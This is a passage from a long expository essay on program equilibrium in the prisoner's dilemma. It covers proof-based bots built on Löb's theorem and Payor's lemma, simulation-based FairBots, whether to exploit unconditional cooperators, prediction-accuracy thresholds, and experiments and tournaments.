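The proof-length limit k has to exceed the length of the Löb-style argument about programs with that limit. Raising k makes the argument longer, because the argument has to mention k. But the argument grows much more slowly than k, since even a limit of one billion takes only ten digits to write.

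Line 3 of Löb's proof is harder to keep short because there the system must verify its own proofs. Critch assumed that the length of such a verification grows in proportion to the length of the proof it checks. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a theorem for one specific proof system. Their bound is weaker, a polynomial of degree 16, but it suffices because the proofs that need checking grow only as a power of the logarithm of k. The whole argument therefore grows much more slowly than k, so k eventually exceeds its length.

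The two programs can have different limits, as long as both are large enough. If DupocBot's limit is too small, it misses opportunities to cooperate but is never exploited. By contrast, Critch and colleagues point out that CupodBot with a limit of ten characters cooperates with a constant defector, because even the simple proof that this opponent defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

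Trying every string is too slow in practice. An alphabet of 100 characters gives 100ᵏ strings of length k, so even a limit of ten allows about 10²⁰ strings. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for verifiers that search more cleverly. They also argue that proof can be more efficient than mutual simulation if programs first try statements that could close the loop between them. *Acausal normalcy* similarly argues that agents' nested arguments about each other can avoid the infinite recursion of nested simulations. The Löb argument also doesn't get longer as ε shrinks, unlike the chain of simulations between two ε-grounded FairBots, but this saves time only if the programs can find the argument efficiently.

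### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Each program searches for a proof about the other's move, but finding one makes DupocBot cooperate and CupodBot defect. Duclaux and colleagues showed that, in their proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates whenever both have the same search limit, whatever its size. DupocBot therefore gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

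Their argument uses the symmetry between the two labels:

1. The proof system represents cooperation and defection by the numbers 0 and 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two labels throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the labels in DupocBot's instructions turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. The statement that DupocBot tries to prove, "CupodBot cooperates with me", becomes the one that CupodBot tries to prove, "DupocBot defects against me".
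3. Since both programs have the same limit, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible in a sound system, because DupocBot would have proved a false statement.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot falls back on defection, and CupodBot falls back on cooperation.

The table gives the outcomes when the limit is large enough, with the row program's move first.

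| | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| CupodBot | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, defect | defect, defect |

Critch and colleagues proved that CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. This helps its opponents but not the player who submits it. That player gets 1 against a copy of CupodBot and 0 against DupocBot.

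Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized their results in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. About 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on how much work it takes the system to verify its own proofs.

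Because Lean checks the proofs, a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. The reader still has to examine ten definitions, since Lean can't check whether they capture the intended game, and trust the library of logic they build on.

The formalization settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search has failed. The difficulty arises, for example, with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against its own copy, and cooperates only if it finds one. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. In a sound system the search must therefore fail, and the program defects. The statement that it defects is true but has no proof within the limit.

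This difficulty arises when DupocBot's opponent cooperates only because the opponent's own proof search has failed. To cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that the search fails, and the proof has to fit within DupocBot's limit. If it fits, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates.

### Proving that one's own cooperation will be returned

CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", cooperates if it can prove that implication and otherwise defects. The implication is a weaker statement than the one DupocBot tries to prove.

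Two copies cooperate because they are the same program with the same input, which makes the two halves of the statement identical and the proof trivial. Adding a space or renaming a variable in one copy makes the proof only slightly longer. Two versions that differ more deeply still cooperate by Löb's theorem, because a proof that both cooperate would also prove the statement that each program is trying to prove.

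CIMCIC is not exploitable either. It cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent also cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which reverses the moves again: it defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. They stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough.

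DIMCID defects against every opponent because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. A proof that DIMCID will defect would show that "I cooperate" is false, which would prove the whole statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC avoids this problem because finding its proof makes it cooperate, so the first half of its statement is true and the statement holds only if the second half is true too.

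### Payor's lemma

Two-player programs can often manage with a single statement about the opponent, but a larger group needs everyone to cooperate together. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a post by Critch, describes a way to do this using a lemma by James Payor:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem starts from the assumption that a proof of x would make x true. Payor's lemma assumes instead that x follows from a proof of that very claim. The proof takes six lines:

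1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended by line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 now has a proof.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Suppose three programs use the same proof system, and let E be the statement that all three cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. A proof of □E → E would therefore make all three cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so E follows. Critch's theorem also covers programs with different proof systems, as long as they all extend PA.

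The programs would also cooperate if they instead searched directly for a proof of E, as DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, but the argument would be longer and more nested. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the new approach and about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The new proof is shorter partly because it doesn't need the sentence L. It also avoids line 3 of Löb's proof, in which the system has to verify its own proofs.

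A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* noticed a possible weakness. The statement □E → E is also true if E has no proof, so a program that could prove that E has no proof would cooperate even if the others defected. This cannot happen in a sound system with unlimited proofs, because if a program proves □E → E, then by Löb's theorem E also has a proof, and everyone does cooperate. Löb's theorem is therefore still useful for showing that the cooperation is safe, even though Payor's lemma doesn't need it to produce cooperation.

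Limited proofs don't offer the same guarantee. A system can sometimes prove that a statement has no proof of up to k characters, and a program with a large enough limit could then cooperate with a defector. To prevent this, the program's author would have to choose the limits so that this proof was too long for the program to find, which again depends on how long a proof that a search has failed has to be.

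### Cooperation between different methods

Two players who write their programs independently may choose different methods, but Oesterheld showed in his 2022 note that their programs can still cooperate. DupocBot, CIMCIC and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with each other. PrudentBot, a stricter relative of DupocBot, also cooperates with them, provided it tolerates the ε-grounded FairBot's small chance of cooperating with a defector. Because cooperation is the best reply to each of these programs, every pair of them also forms an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

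DupocBot and the ε-grounded FairBot show how proof and simulation work together. Let D be the statement that DupocBot cooperates, and G the statement that the FairBot is certain to cooperate.

1. □G → D, because DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the FairBot will.
2. D → G, because the FairBot either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
3. □G → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. G, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

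DupocBot finds the proof of G and cooperates. When the FairBot simulates DupocBot, the simulated program finds the same proof, so the FairBot cooperates too. The chain of simulations ends after one step because DupocBot doesn't run its opponent. The FairBot therefore doesn't need its random draw against DupocBot, though it still needs one against a copy of itself.

CIMCIC's case is simpler and doesn't require Löb's theorem. CIMCIC needs to prove that if it cooperates, so does the FairBot, and this follows directly from the FairBot's instructions.

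PA contains no random events, so Oesterheld represents randomness as a string of random bits that each program receives as an extra input. A proof can then treat the strings that make the FairBot cooperate outright separately from those that make it run its opponent.

The copy-checking program is the exception, since it defects against every text but its own, and DupocBot and CIMCIC defect in return.

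### What proof stands for in practice

All of these programs are short, and it is fairly easy to prove from their instructions how they behave. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld asked what programs anyone can prove things about in practice. A large neural network computes its output from an enormous number of learned parameters and has no short instruction that determines when it will cooperate. Simulation has an advantage here because it requires only running the network. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks, and suggest that research into how networks work internally might help one system predict another.

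Filan replied that the proofs are supposed to model players who have good beliefs about each other, even if they can't prove those beliefs. Oesterheld agreed, but called this a more metaphorical reading and said that the mathematical model differs somewhat from how cooperation would really work.

A player who requires high confidence, rather than proof, that the opponent will cooperate before cooperating will still seldom be exploited, provided the confidence is justified. It is harder to show that two such players would reach that confidence. DupocBot's cooperation depends on Löb's theorem, which concerns proofs, and Filan said that something like it may or may not hold for beliefs.

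Payor's lemma may be a better starting point than Löb's theorem. *Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend too heavily on the exact strength of the players' proof systems, even when each player is confident that both systems are sound. It also describes Payor's lemma as easier to extend to probabilities. According to the reference page *Payor's Lemma*, if that extension works, it could lead to cooperation between programs that read each other's source code but remain uncertain.

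## Whether to cooperate with those who cooperate unconditionally

Tit-for-tat, the ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot all cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Each gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting, and an unconditional cooperator never retaliates. Barasz and colleagues consider the lost point DupocBot's main shortcoming. Tit-for-tat loses this point in every round.

### Conditional and reciprocal cooperation

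Danielson, in *Artificial Morality*, compared two rules for deciding whom to cooperate with. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it, as logical tit-for-tat does. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players who are willing to cooperate if it cooperates and to defect if it defects. These are the policies CDCD and DDCD, respectively, in the metagame table.

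Danielson wrote working approximations of both rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reciprocal program does as well as the conditional one against itself, the conditional program and a constant defector. It does better only against an unconditional cooperator, where it gets 3 instead of 2.

*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains for it. David Gauthier, whose conditional rule Danielson was trying to improve, replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster".

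Barasz and colleagues think this reaction comes from picturing the opponent as a person. In their example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out, which would spread the virus. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but you know that it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating.

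The example is persuasive because nobody cares about the virus. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if you cared about it as much as you care about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The same applies to a person who would feel bad about exploiting a trusting stranger. If the payoffs 3 and 2 already include everything the player cares about, any reason to spare the stranger has to come from how others would respond.

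### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to cooperate with DupocBot and with copies of itself, but not with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and a proof that the other program will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. Unconditional cooperators fail the second condition because they cooperate with DefectBot.

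```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves that opponent(PrudentBot) == cooperate
            and PA+1 proves that opponent(DefectBot) == defect:
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

The search in Peano arithmetic (PA) protects PrudentBot from exploitation, just as it protects DupocBot. PrudentBot also searches in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, to check that the opponent doesn't cooperate with everyone.

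The check needs the axiom that PA is consistent even for an opponent as simple as DupocBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent, DupocBot would find such a proof and cooperate. Proving that DupocBot defects therefore requires assuming PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove about itself.

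Using PA+1 for both searches would not work either. Proving that a copy of this modified program defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove. The modified program would therefore defect against its own copy. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot can use an even stronger system to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, which lets it cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

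Two copies of PrudentBot cooperate for the following reasons:

1. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so each copy passes the other's check.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists. It can therefore prove that the copies will cooperate if there is a proof that they cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that they cooperate, and both copies find the proof.

The table shows what PrudentBot's two searches find, with PrudentBot's payoff first in each pair. The last column gives the payoffs when DupocBot plays the same opponent.

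| Opponent | Proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot? | Proof that it defects against DefectBot? | PrudentBot's move | Payoffs | DupocBot's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| DupocBot | yes | yes | cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | yes | no | defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | no | yes | defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues showed that if a program considers only what PA can prove about its own game with the opponent, and PA proves that the program cooperates with DupocBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. DupocBot will find that proof and cooperate, and PA can prove that it will. The program then cannot distinguish DupocBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it.

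In their interview, Filan and Oesterheld discussed a test closer to Danielson's rule. A program would first look for a proof of "if I defect, my opponent cooperates", and defect if it found one. Otherwise it would continue as an ordinary proof-based program. At first they thought the program would cooperate with its own copy, but Oesterheld then suspected that the limits on what a system can prove about itself would cause trouble.

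If the program continues as DupocBot does, there is a simpler problem. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, so a proof that the opponent cooperates also proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates". The program would therefore defect against every opponent it could prove would cooperate, including its own copy. Danielson's rule is about whether the opponent's cooperation depends on the program's own, and the logical "if" does not capture that dependence.

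PrudentBot avoids this problem by checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Oesterheld called this approach "much more hacky", because it doesn't test whether defecting would make the opponent defect. An opponent could recognise DefectBot's text, defect against it, and cooperate with everyone else. PrudentBot would cooperate with this opponent even though it could safely exploit it.

### When exploiting a cooperator backfires

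A program that looks like an unconditional cooperator may be part of a larger strategy. Oesterheld described a player who chooses at random from a list of programs:

1. CooperateBot.
2. A program that cooperates if you would cooperate with program 1.
3. A program that cooperates if you would cooperate with program 2, and so on down the list.

Suppose the player chooses program 1, CooperateBot, with probability 5 per cent, and each later program is 95 per cent as likely as the one before. If you cooperate with all of them, they all cooperate with you and you get 2 points. If you defect only against CooperateBot, you gain 1 point in 5 per cent of games. But program 2 then defects against you, so you lose 2 points in 4.75 per cent of games and your average falls to 1.955.

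PrudentBot does much worse. It defects against CooperateBot, so program 2 defects against it. PrudentBot therefore defects against program 2, which makes program 3 defect, and so on. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 3 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.10, while DupocBot gets 2.

But PrudentBot earns 1 point more than DupocBot against an ordinary CooperateBot, so it is the better choice if ordinary CooperateBots are more than 0.9 times as common as players using this list.

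Oesterheld thought the right choice depends on where the opponent came from. Nobody has a strategic reason to simulate how you treat a rock with "cooperate" written on it, so you can defect against it. In a programming tournament he would also mostly try to exploit unconditional cooperators, since he guessed that perhaps 30 per cent of entries don't work as intended. But if someone who had published research on program equilibrium submitted a CooperateBot, he would suspect that another program was testing how he treated it.

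Filan was more inclined to exploit unconditional cooperators. He pointed out that the world contains many more inanimate objects than agents, and that people do submit badly designed programs. A program could try to tell whether someone had designed its opponent strategically, and defect if not. However, two well-disposed programs might judge this differently, and one might get it wrong. He added that a more complicated program is harder for others to prove things about, which matters if they cooperate only after finding a proof.

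Even PrudentBot's simpler check can prevent cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it fails a check that requires it to always defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore used a version of PrudentBot that requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability. If ε is 0.05 and the required probability is 0.99, the FairBot fails because it defects with probability 0.95, and PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot then averages 1.10 and the FairBot 0.95. If the required probability were 0.95 or less, each would get 2.

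### No program is best against everyone

The list of programs punishes players for exploiting CooperateBot, but an opponent can punish or reward any other feature of a program. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X would get at most 1 against this opponent, while a different program could get 3 by defecting. So no program can do best against every opponent.

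Excluding opponents that react to a program's exact text does not avoid this. Barasz and colleagues considered a class of programs, including DupocBot and PrudentBot, that decide using only proofs about how their opponents behave. If two programs in this class ever behave differently, some third program in the class cooperates with one and defects against the other.

Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. DupocBot and PrudentBot protect themselves by defecting against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and each gets 1 point. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, and a program that cooperated with DefectBot but defected against TrollBot would get 3.

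A program may also face an opponent that requires more elaborate reasoning than the program can do. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots and report that any program in the class that defects against DefectBot will not reach mutual cooperation with any FairBot beyond some point in the series.

Barasz and colleagues still prefer PrudentBot because they don't expect opponents such as TrollBot to arise naturally. They expect most opponents either to ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or to respond to them sensibly, as DupocBot and PrudentBot do. They had not found a way to formalize this argument.

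### Testing by simulation

Oesterheld suggested that the ε-grounded FairBot, which relies on simulation, could first check whether its opponent is CooperateBot or a program that never looks at the other program's code, and defect if so. He thought such checks would help in a tournament but found them unsatisfying, because each catches only a particular kind of unconditional cooperator.

Alternatively, the FairBot could copy PrudentBot's check by running its opponent against DefectBot, and defect if the opponent cooperates. The extra simulation doesn't start an endless chain, because DefectBot never simulates anyone. But a copy of the modified FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, even with DefectBot, so it sometimes looks like an unconditional cooperator. If x is the probability that two copies cooperate, then

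x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − ε)x,

because the copied move matters only if the program neither cooperates outright nor mistakes its opponent for an unconditional cooperator. The solution is x = 1/(2 − ε), or about 51 per cent when ε is 0.05. Reducing ε doesn't help, because the chain of simulations gets longer and gives the programs more chances to make this mistake.

Repeating the check helps. If the program exploits only opponents that cooperate with DefectBot in three separate runs, the chance of a mistake at each step falls from ε to ε³. When ε is 0.05, two copies then cooperate more than 99 per cent of the time. The modified FairBot still defects against CooperateBot 95 per cent of the time.

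Simulating Danielson's rule is harder. Filan wanted his program to check whether the opponent would still cooperate with "a version of me that defects", but could not say exactly what that version would be. Replacing his program with DefectBot would change the code the opponent reads. Oesterheld suggested that the question would be clearer if programs could run each other but not read each other's code. One could then replace every call the opponent makes to the program with a fixed move and see how the opponent responds.

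### Drift in a population

According to Philipps's summary, Danielson answered the "moral monster" charge with an argument about populations. Conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators by cooperating with them. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators, so conditional cooperators indirectly support defectors too. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out the unconditional cooperators and, with them, the defectors, as a farmer might get rid of foxes by killing the rabbits they eat.

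The same problem affects tit-for-tat in repeated games. Suppose strategies with higher average payoffs become more common. In a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators, everyone cooperates and averages 2. Neither strategy has an advantage, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards by chance.

Now let a few constant defectors arrive. With δ at 0.9, a defector averages 1.2 against tit-for-tat and 3 against an unconditional cooperator. If u is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector's average is

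1.2(1 − u) + 3u = 1.2 + 1.8u,

which exceeds 2 once u is above 4/9. Tit-for-tat can therefore resist defectors when nearly everyone uses it, but not after unconditional cooperators have grown to about 44 per cent of the population.

Against a defector, tit-for-tat averages 0.9 and an unconditional cooperator gets 0, so the unconditional cooperators decline faster. Once they have gone, cooperation can recover if tit-for-tat still makes up more than a ninth of the population, because it then does better than constant defection. Below that share, defectors take over.

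Mistakes can make unconditional cooperators spread even without random drift. If each player misreads 1 per cent of moves and δ is 0.95, two tit-for-tat players average about 1.86, while an unconditional cooperator averages 1.98 against tit-for-tat because it never answers a defection with another. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators would grow to about 93 per cent of the population, but constant defection has the highest payoff once they pass about 46 per cent. The same figures apply to the ε-grounded FairBot with ε at 0.05.

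PrudentBot prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading directly, because they get 0 against it while two PrudentBots get 2 each. But DupocBot also gets 2 against PrudentBot and against its own copies, so it can drift into a population of PrudentBots. If the PrudentBots died out, unconditional cooperators could then drift in among the DupocBots, so PrudentBot adds a step to this route to defection but doesn't block it.

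For repeated games, Filan suggested defecting at random to test for unconditional cooperators and otherwise playing a slightly forgiving tit-for-tat, in case the opponent is running the same test. Suppose the tester defects once, cooperates in the next round, and then defects forever if the opponent did not retaliate. With δ at 0.9, the test gains 9.1 discounted points against an unconditional cooperator and loses 0.8 against tit-for-tat. If those are the only possible opponents, the test is worthwhile when at least about 8 per cent of them are unconditional cooperators. Against grim trigger, the single defection loses 8.9 points because the opponent never cooperates again.

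Philipps objected to using the population argument as a guide to how people should behave. Applied to society, he argued, it would imply that we should get rid of careless people so that profiteers have nobody to cheat. He concluded that the attempt to derive morality from rationality had failed at this point, but he took Danielson's argument seriously because people use similar reasoning in law and politics.

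## Cooperating on imperfect predictions: thresholds and experiments

A sound proof about an opponent is never wrong, but most predictions are less certain. People judge each other from conversation and experience, and a program may see only part of its opponent's code. Logical tit-for-tat can still give an opponent a reason to cooperate if its predictions are accurate enough.

### The accuracy threshold

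Suppose your opponent follows logical tit-for-tat and predicts your move correctly with probability q, whichever move you make. If you cooperate, the opponent also cooperates with probability q, so you expect 2q points. If you defect, the opponent defects with probability q, which gives you 1, and otherwise cooperates, which gives you 3. You therefore expect

q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q.

Cooperating earns more when 2q exceeds 3 − 2q, which means that q must exceed 3/4.

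| Accuracy (q) | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the prediction is no better than a coin toss, and defecting earns exactly one point more than cooperating, as it does against any fixed move.

For other payoffs, cooperating earns qR + (1 − q)S and defecting earns qP + (1 − q)T. Cooperating is better when

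q > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold is above 1/2 in every prisoner's dilemma because T − S is always larger than R − P. The formula only compares the average payoffs that go with each move, and whether that comparison should guide a choice is a separate question.

The ε-grounded FairBot seems to need less accuracy, since cooperation is still a best reply to it when ε is 1/2. The reason is that all its errors go one way. It sometimes cooperates with a defector, but it never defects against a certain cooperator. To cover both cases, let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates if you cooperate, and d the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating earns 2a and defecting earns 1 + 2d, so cooperating is better when

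a − d > 1/2.

For the FairBot, a is 1 and d is ε. For a predictor that errs equally often on both moves, a is q and d is 1 − q, which gives the threshold of 3/4. The incentive to cooperate depends on a − d, which is how much the opponent's behaviour changes with yours. A predictor that forecasts cooperation for everyone will be right 90 per cent of the time in a population where 90 per cent cooperate, but its a − d is zero, so it gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

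The threshold applies to a single matcher facing an opponent who chooses freely. When both players match, their errors compound, as they do when two FairBots misread each other's moves. Two matchers who are each 90 per cent accurate and always follow their predictions cooperate only half the time and average 1.5 points. Any accuracy short of 100 per cent gives the same result, because nothing in the rule favours cooperation over defection. If both cooperate regardless of their predictions 5 per cent of the time, their overall cooperation rate rises to about 60 per cent.

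### A leader and a follower

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that the prisoner's dilemma has the payoff structure of a symmetrical Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a closed box only if it forecast that you would leave a second box behind. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this description exactly if each player has an open box that always contains 1 point and a closed box that contains 2 points if the other player cooperates and nothing otherwise. Cooperating means taking only the closed box, for 2 or 0 points, and defecting means taking both, for 3 or 1.

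In Newcomb's problem, dominance favours taking both boxes, while expected payoff favours the closed box alone if the predictor is reliable. Brams used a resolution by John Ferejohn that makes the two principles consistent. One way to remove the conflict is to sort the possible cases by whether the prediction is right instead of by what the predictor has done:

| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
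|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 3 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so dominance no longer favors either choice, and comparing expected payoffs gives the threshold of 3/4 again. The ordinary table is based on the assumption that your choice does not affect the other player's move, and this one on the assumption that it does not affect whether the prediction is right. These assumptions can both hold only if the prediction is right exactly half the time.

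Brams then assumed that both players can predict each other, with one as leader and the other as follower. He found that the result agrees with the metagame solution and gives it a probabilistic basis. In the metagame, Column matches Row's action, and Row cooperates only if Column's policy is to match. Suppose Row is the leader and Column the follower, and that Column predicts Row's action and Row predicts Column's policy, each with 90 per cent accuracy.

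If Column matches, Row gets 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting. Column could instead always defect and hope that Row misjudges its policy, which would earn it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Matching earns it 1.98, because Row then usually cooperates and Column's errors sometimes bring it 3 points. But if Row recognises Column's policy only 60 per cent of the time, matching earns 1.62 and always defecting earns 1.8. The arrangement therefore works only if Column reliably predicts Row's action and Row reliably predicts Column's policy.

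### Players who think their intentions show

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) examines what happens if people merely believe that others can read their intentions. A "translucent" player intends to cooperate and believes that, if they switched to defection, the other player would notice with probability α and defect in response. Otherwise, the other player would cooperate with probability β.

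With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, sticking to cooperation earns 2β on average. Switching to defection earns 1 + 2(1 − α)β, because the other player now cooperates only if they would have done so anyway and fail to notice the switch. Cooperating is better when αβ > 1/2, which is the earlier condition a − d > 1/2 with a = β and d = (1 − α)β. In general, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, Capraro and Halpern's condition is αβb > c.

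A translucent player therefore has reason to cooperate only if they expect the other player to be both observant and cooperative. If α and β are both 0.8, cooperating earns 1.6 and defecting 1.32. If β falls to 0.6, cooperating earns 1.2 and defecting 1.24, since a player who expects less cooperation has less to lose from being caught. The other player in this model follows only half of logical tit-for-tat, because they punish a defection they detect but don't become more cooperative when they see a sign of cooperation.

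In typical laboratory games, players are anonymous and communicate through computers, so they can't accidentally reveal their intentions. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where facial expressions and leaked plans reveal intentions. They cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. The condition for cooperating depends only on the player's beliefs, so a player who believes others can detect their intentions can be led to cooperate even if that belief is wrong.

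The model predicts more cooperation when the benefit is large compared with the cost, and experiments support this. Capraro and Halpern cite one in which close to 80 per cent of players cooperated when the benefit was ten times the cost, a ratio at which αβ need only exceed 0.1. The model also fits the finding that people contribute more to a shared pool in larger groups, where more people might notice a defection. But a model by Charness and Rabin, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever does worst, fits the same findings without assuming that players predict one another. Capraro and Halpern acknowledged that experimenters still had to establish whether people believe they are translucent, and to what extent.

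### Experiments on people

A player who follows logical tit-for-tat and learns that the other has cooperated should cooperate too. But in Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), many subjects defected when they knew the opponent's choice, even if the opponent had cooperated, and cooperated when they did not know it. According to Capraro and Halpern, 90 per cent defected when they knew the opponent's choice and 63 per cent when they did not.

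This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose the same option however some fact turns out, you should also choose it before you find out. If the 90 per cent figure gives equal weight to the two kinds of news, at most 20 per cent of subjects would have cooperated after at least one kind of news. At least 80 per cent would have defected either way, so by the principle they should also have defected without any news.

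Few of these subjects can have been following logical tit-for-tat, because most of them defected when told that the other player had cooperated, which is as good as a perfect prediction of cooperation. They behaved more like people who hope the other player will match their choice. While the other player's choice was unknown, some of them may have felt that their own choice could still influence it, which Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking. The translucency model gives a similar explanation, in which a player whose move you already know can no longer respond to signs of your intentions, so you risk nothing by defecting.

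Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) studied forecasting more directly by having subjects talk to each other and then forecast each other's choice in a one-shot game. Conversation gives players a basis for prediction that an anonymous game does not. Such forecasts can be right more than three-quarters of the time and still be too weak to support cooperation. Suppose that 75 of 100 players cooperate, and that the forecasters expect cooperation from 68 of these 75 and from 15 of the 25 defectors. They are right about 78 players. But the chance of being expected to cooperate is 0.91 for a cooperator and 0.60 for a defector, a difference of only 0.31. If the forecasters cooperated only with players they expected to cooperate, those players would still do better by defecting.

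It is also unclear whether people's forecasts cause them to cooperate. Conversation lets people make promises or come to like each other, and either could lead them to cooperate without forecasting anything. Someone who has already decided to cooperate may also expect the same of others, so the choice may produce the forecast. Evidence for the rule would have to show that people change their move when they have reason to change their forecast.

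### Tournaments of programs that read each other

Programmers have held at least two tournaments in which programs playing the prisoner's dilemma could read each other's source code. Alex Mennen ran one on the internet forum LessWrong and published the results in 2013. Oesterheld recalled in Filan's interview that many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

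A check of this kind fails because a word in the code doesn't reliably indicate what the program does. If a program that cooperates and one that defects both include the word, they get the same response, so a − d is zero.

Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site. Entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran too long were disqualified. A popular strategy was to cooperate with any opponent whose code contained a string that, taken by itself, indicated cooperation. Filan did not think this quite made sense on reflection, but he considered simple text checks better than nothing for entrants who could not fit a real analysis within the limits.

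The Manifold rules also rewarded collusion between an entrant's own programs, which didn't require good prediction. Each entrant could submit up to three programs, and people could bet on which would win. Filan realised afterwards that he should have submitted two programs that cooperated with his third and defected against everyone else, and then bet on the third. Both he and Oesterheld were speaking from memory, and neither gave scores. Their accounts suggest that the entrants relied mostly on recognising text, so the tournaments are weak evidence about how well logical tit-for-tat performs.

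### Seeing only how similar the other player is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave players much less information than source code would. Each player submits a policy, and each policy then receives a single number, which is the difference between the two policies plus some random noise. In the simplest case, a policy is a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is at or below the threshold and defects otherwise. The difference between two such policies is the distance between their thresholds.

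Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and both players choose a threshold of 1. The policies are identical, so each sees only noise, which never exceeds 1, and both always cooperate. Now suppose you lower your threshold to 0.8 in order to defect more often. The distance between the policies becomes 0.2, which the noise adds to:

- Your policy cooperates if the noise is at most 0.6, so it cooperates 60 per cent of the time.
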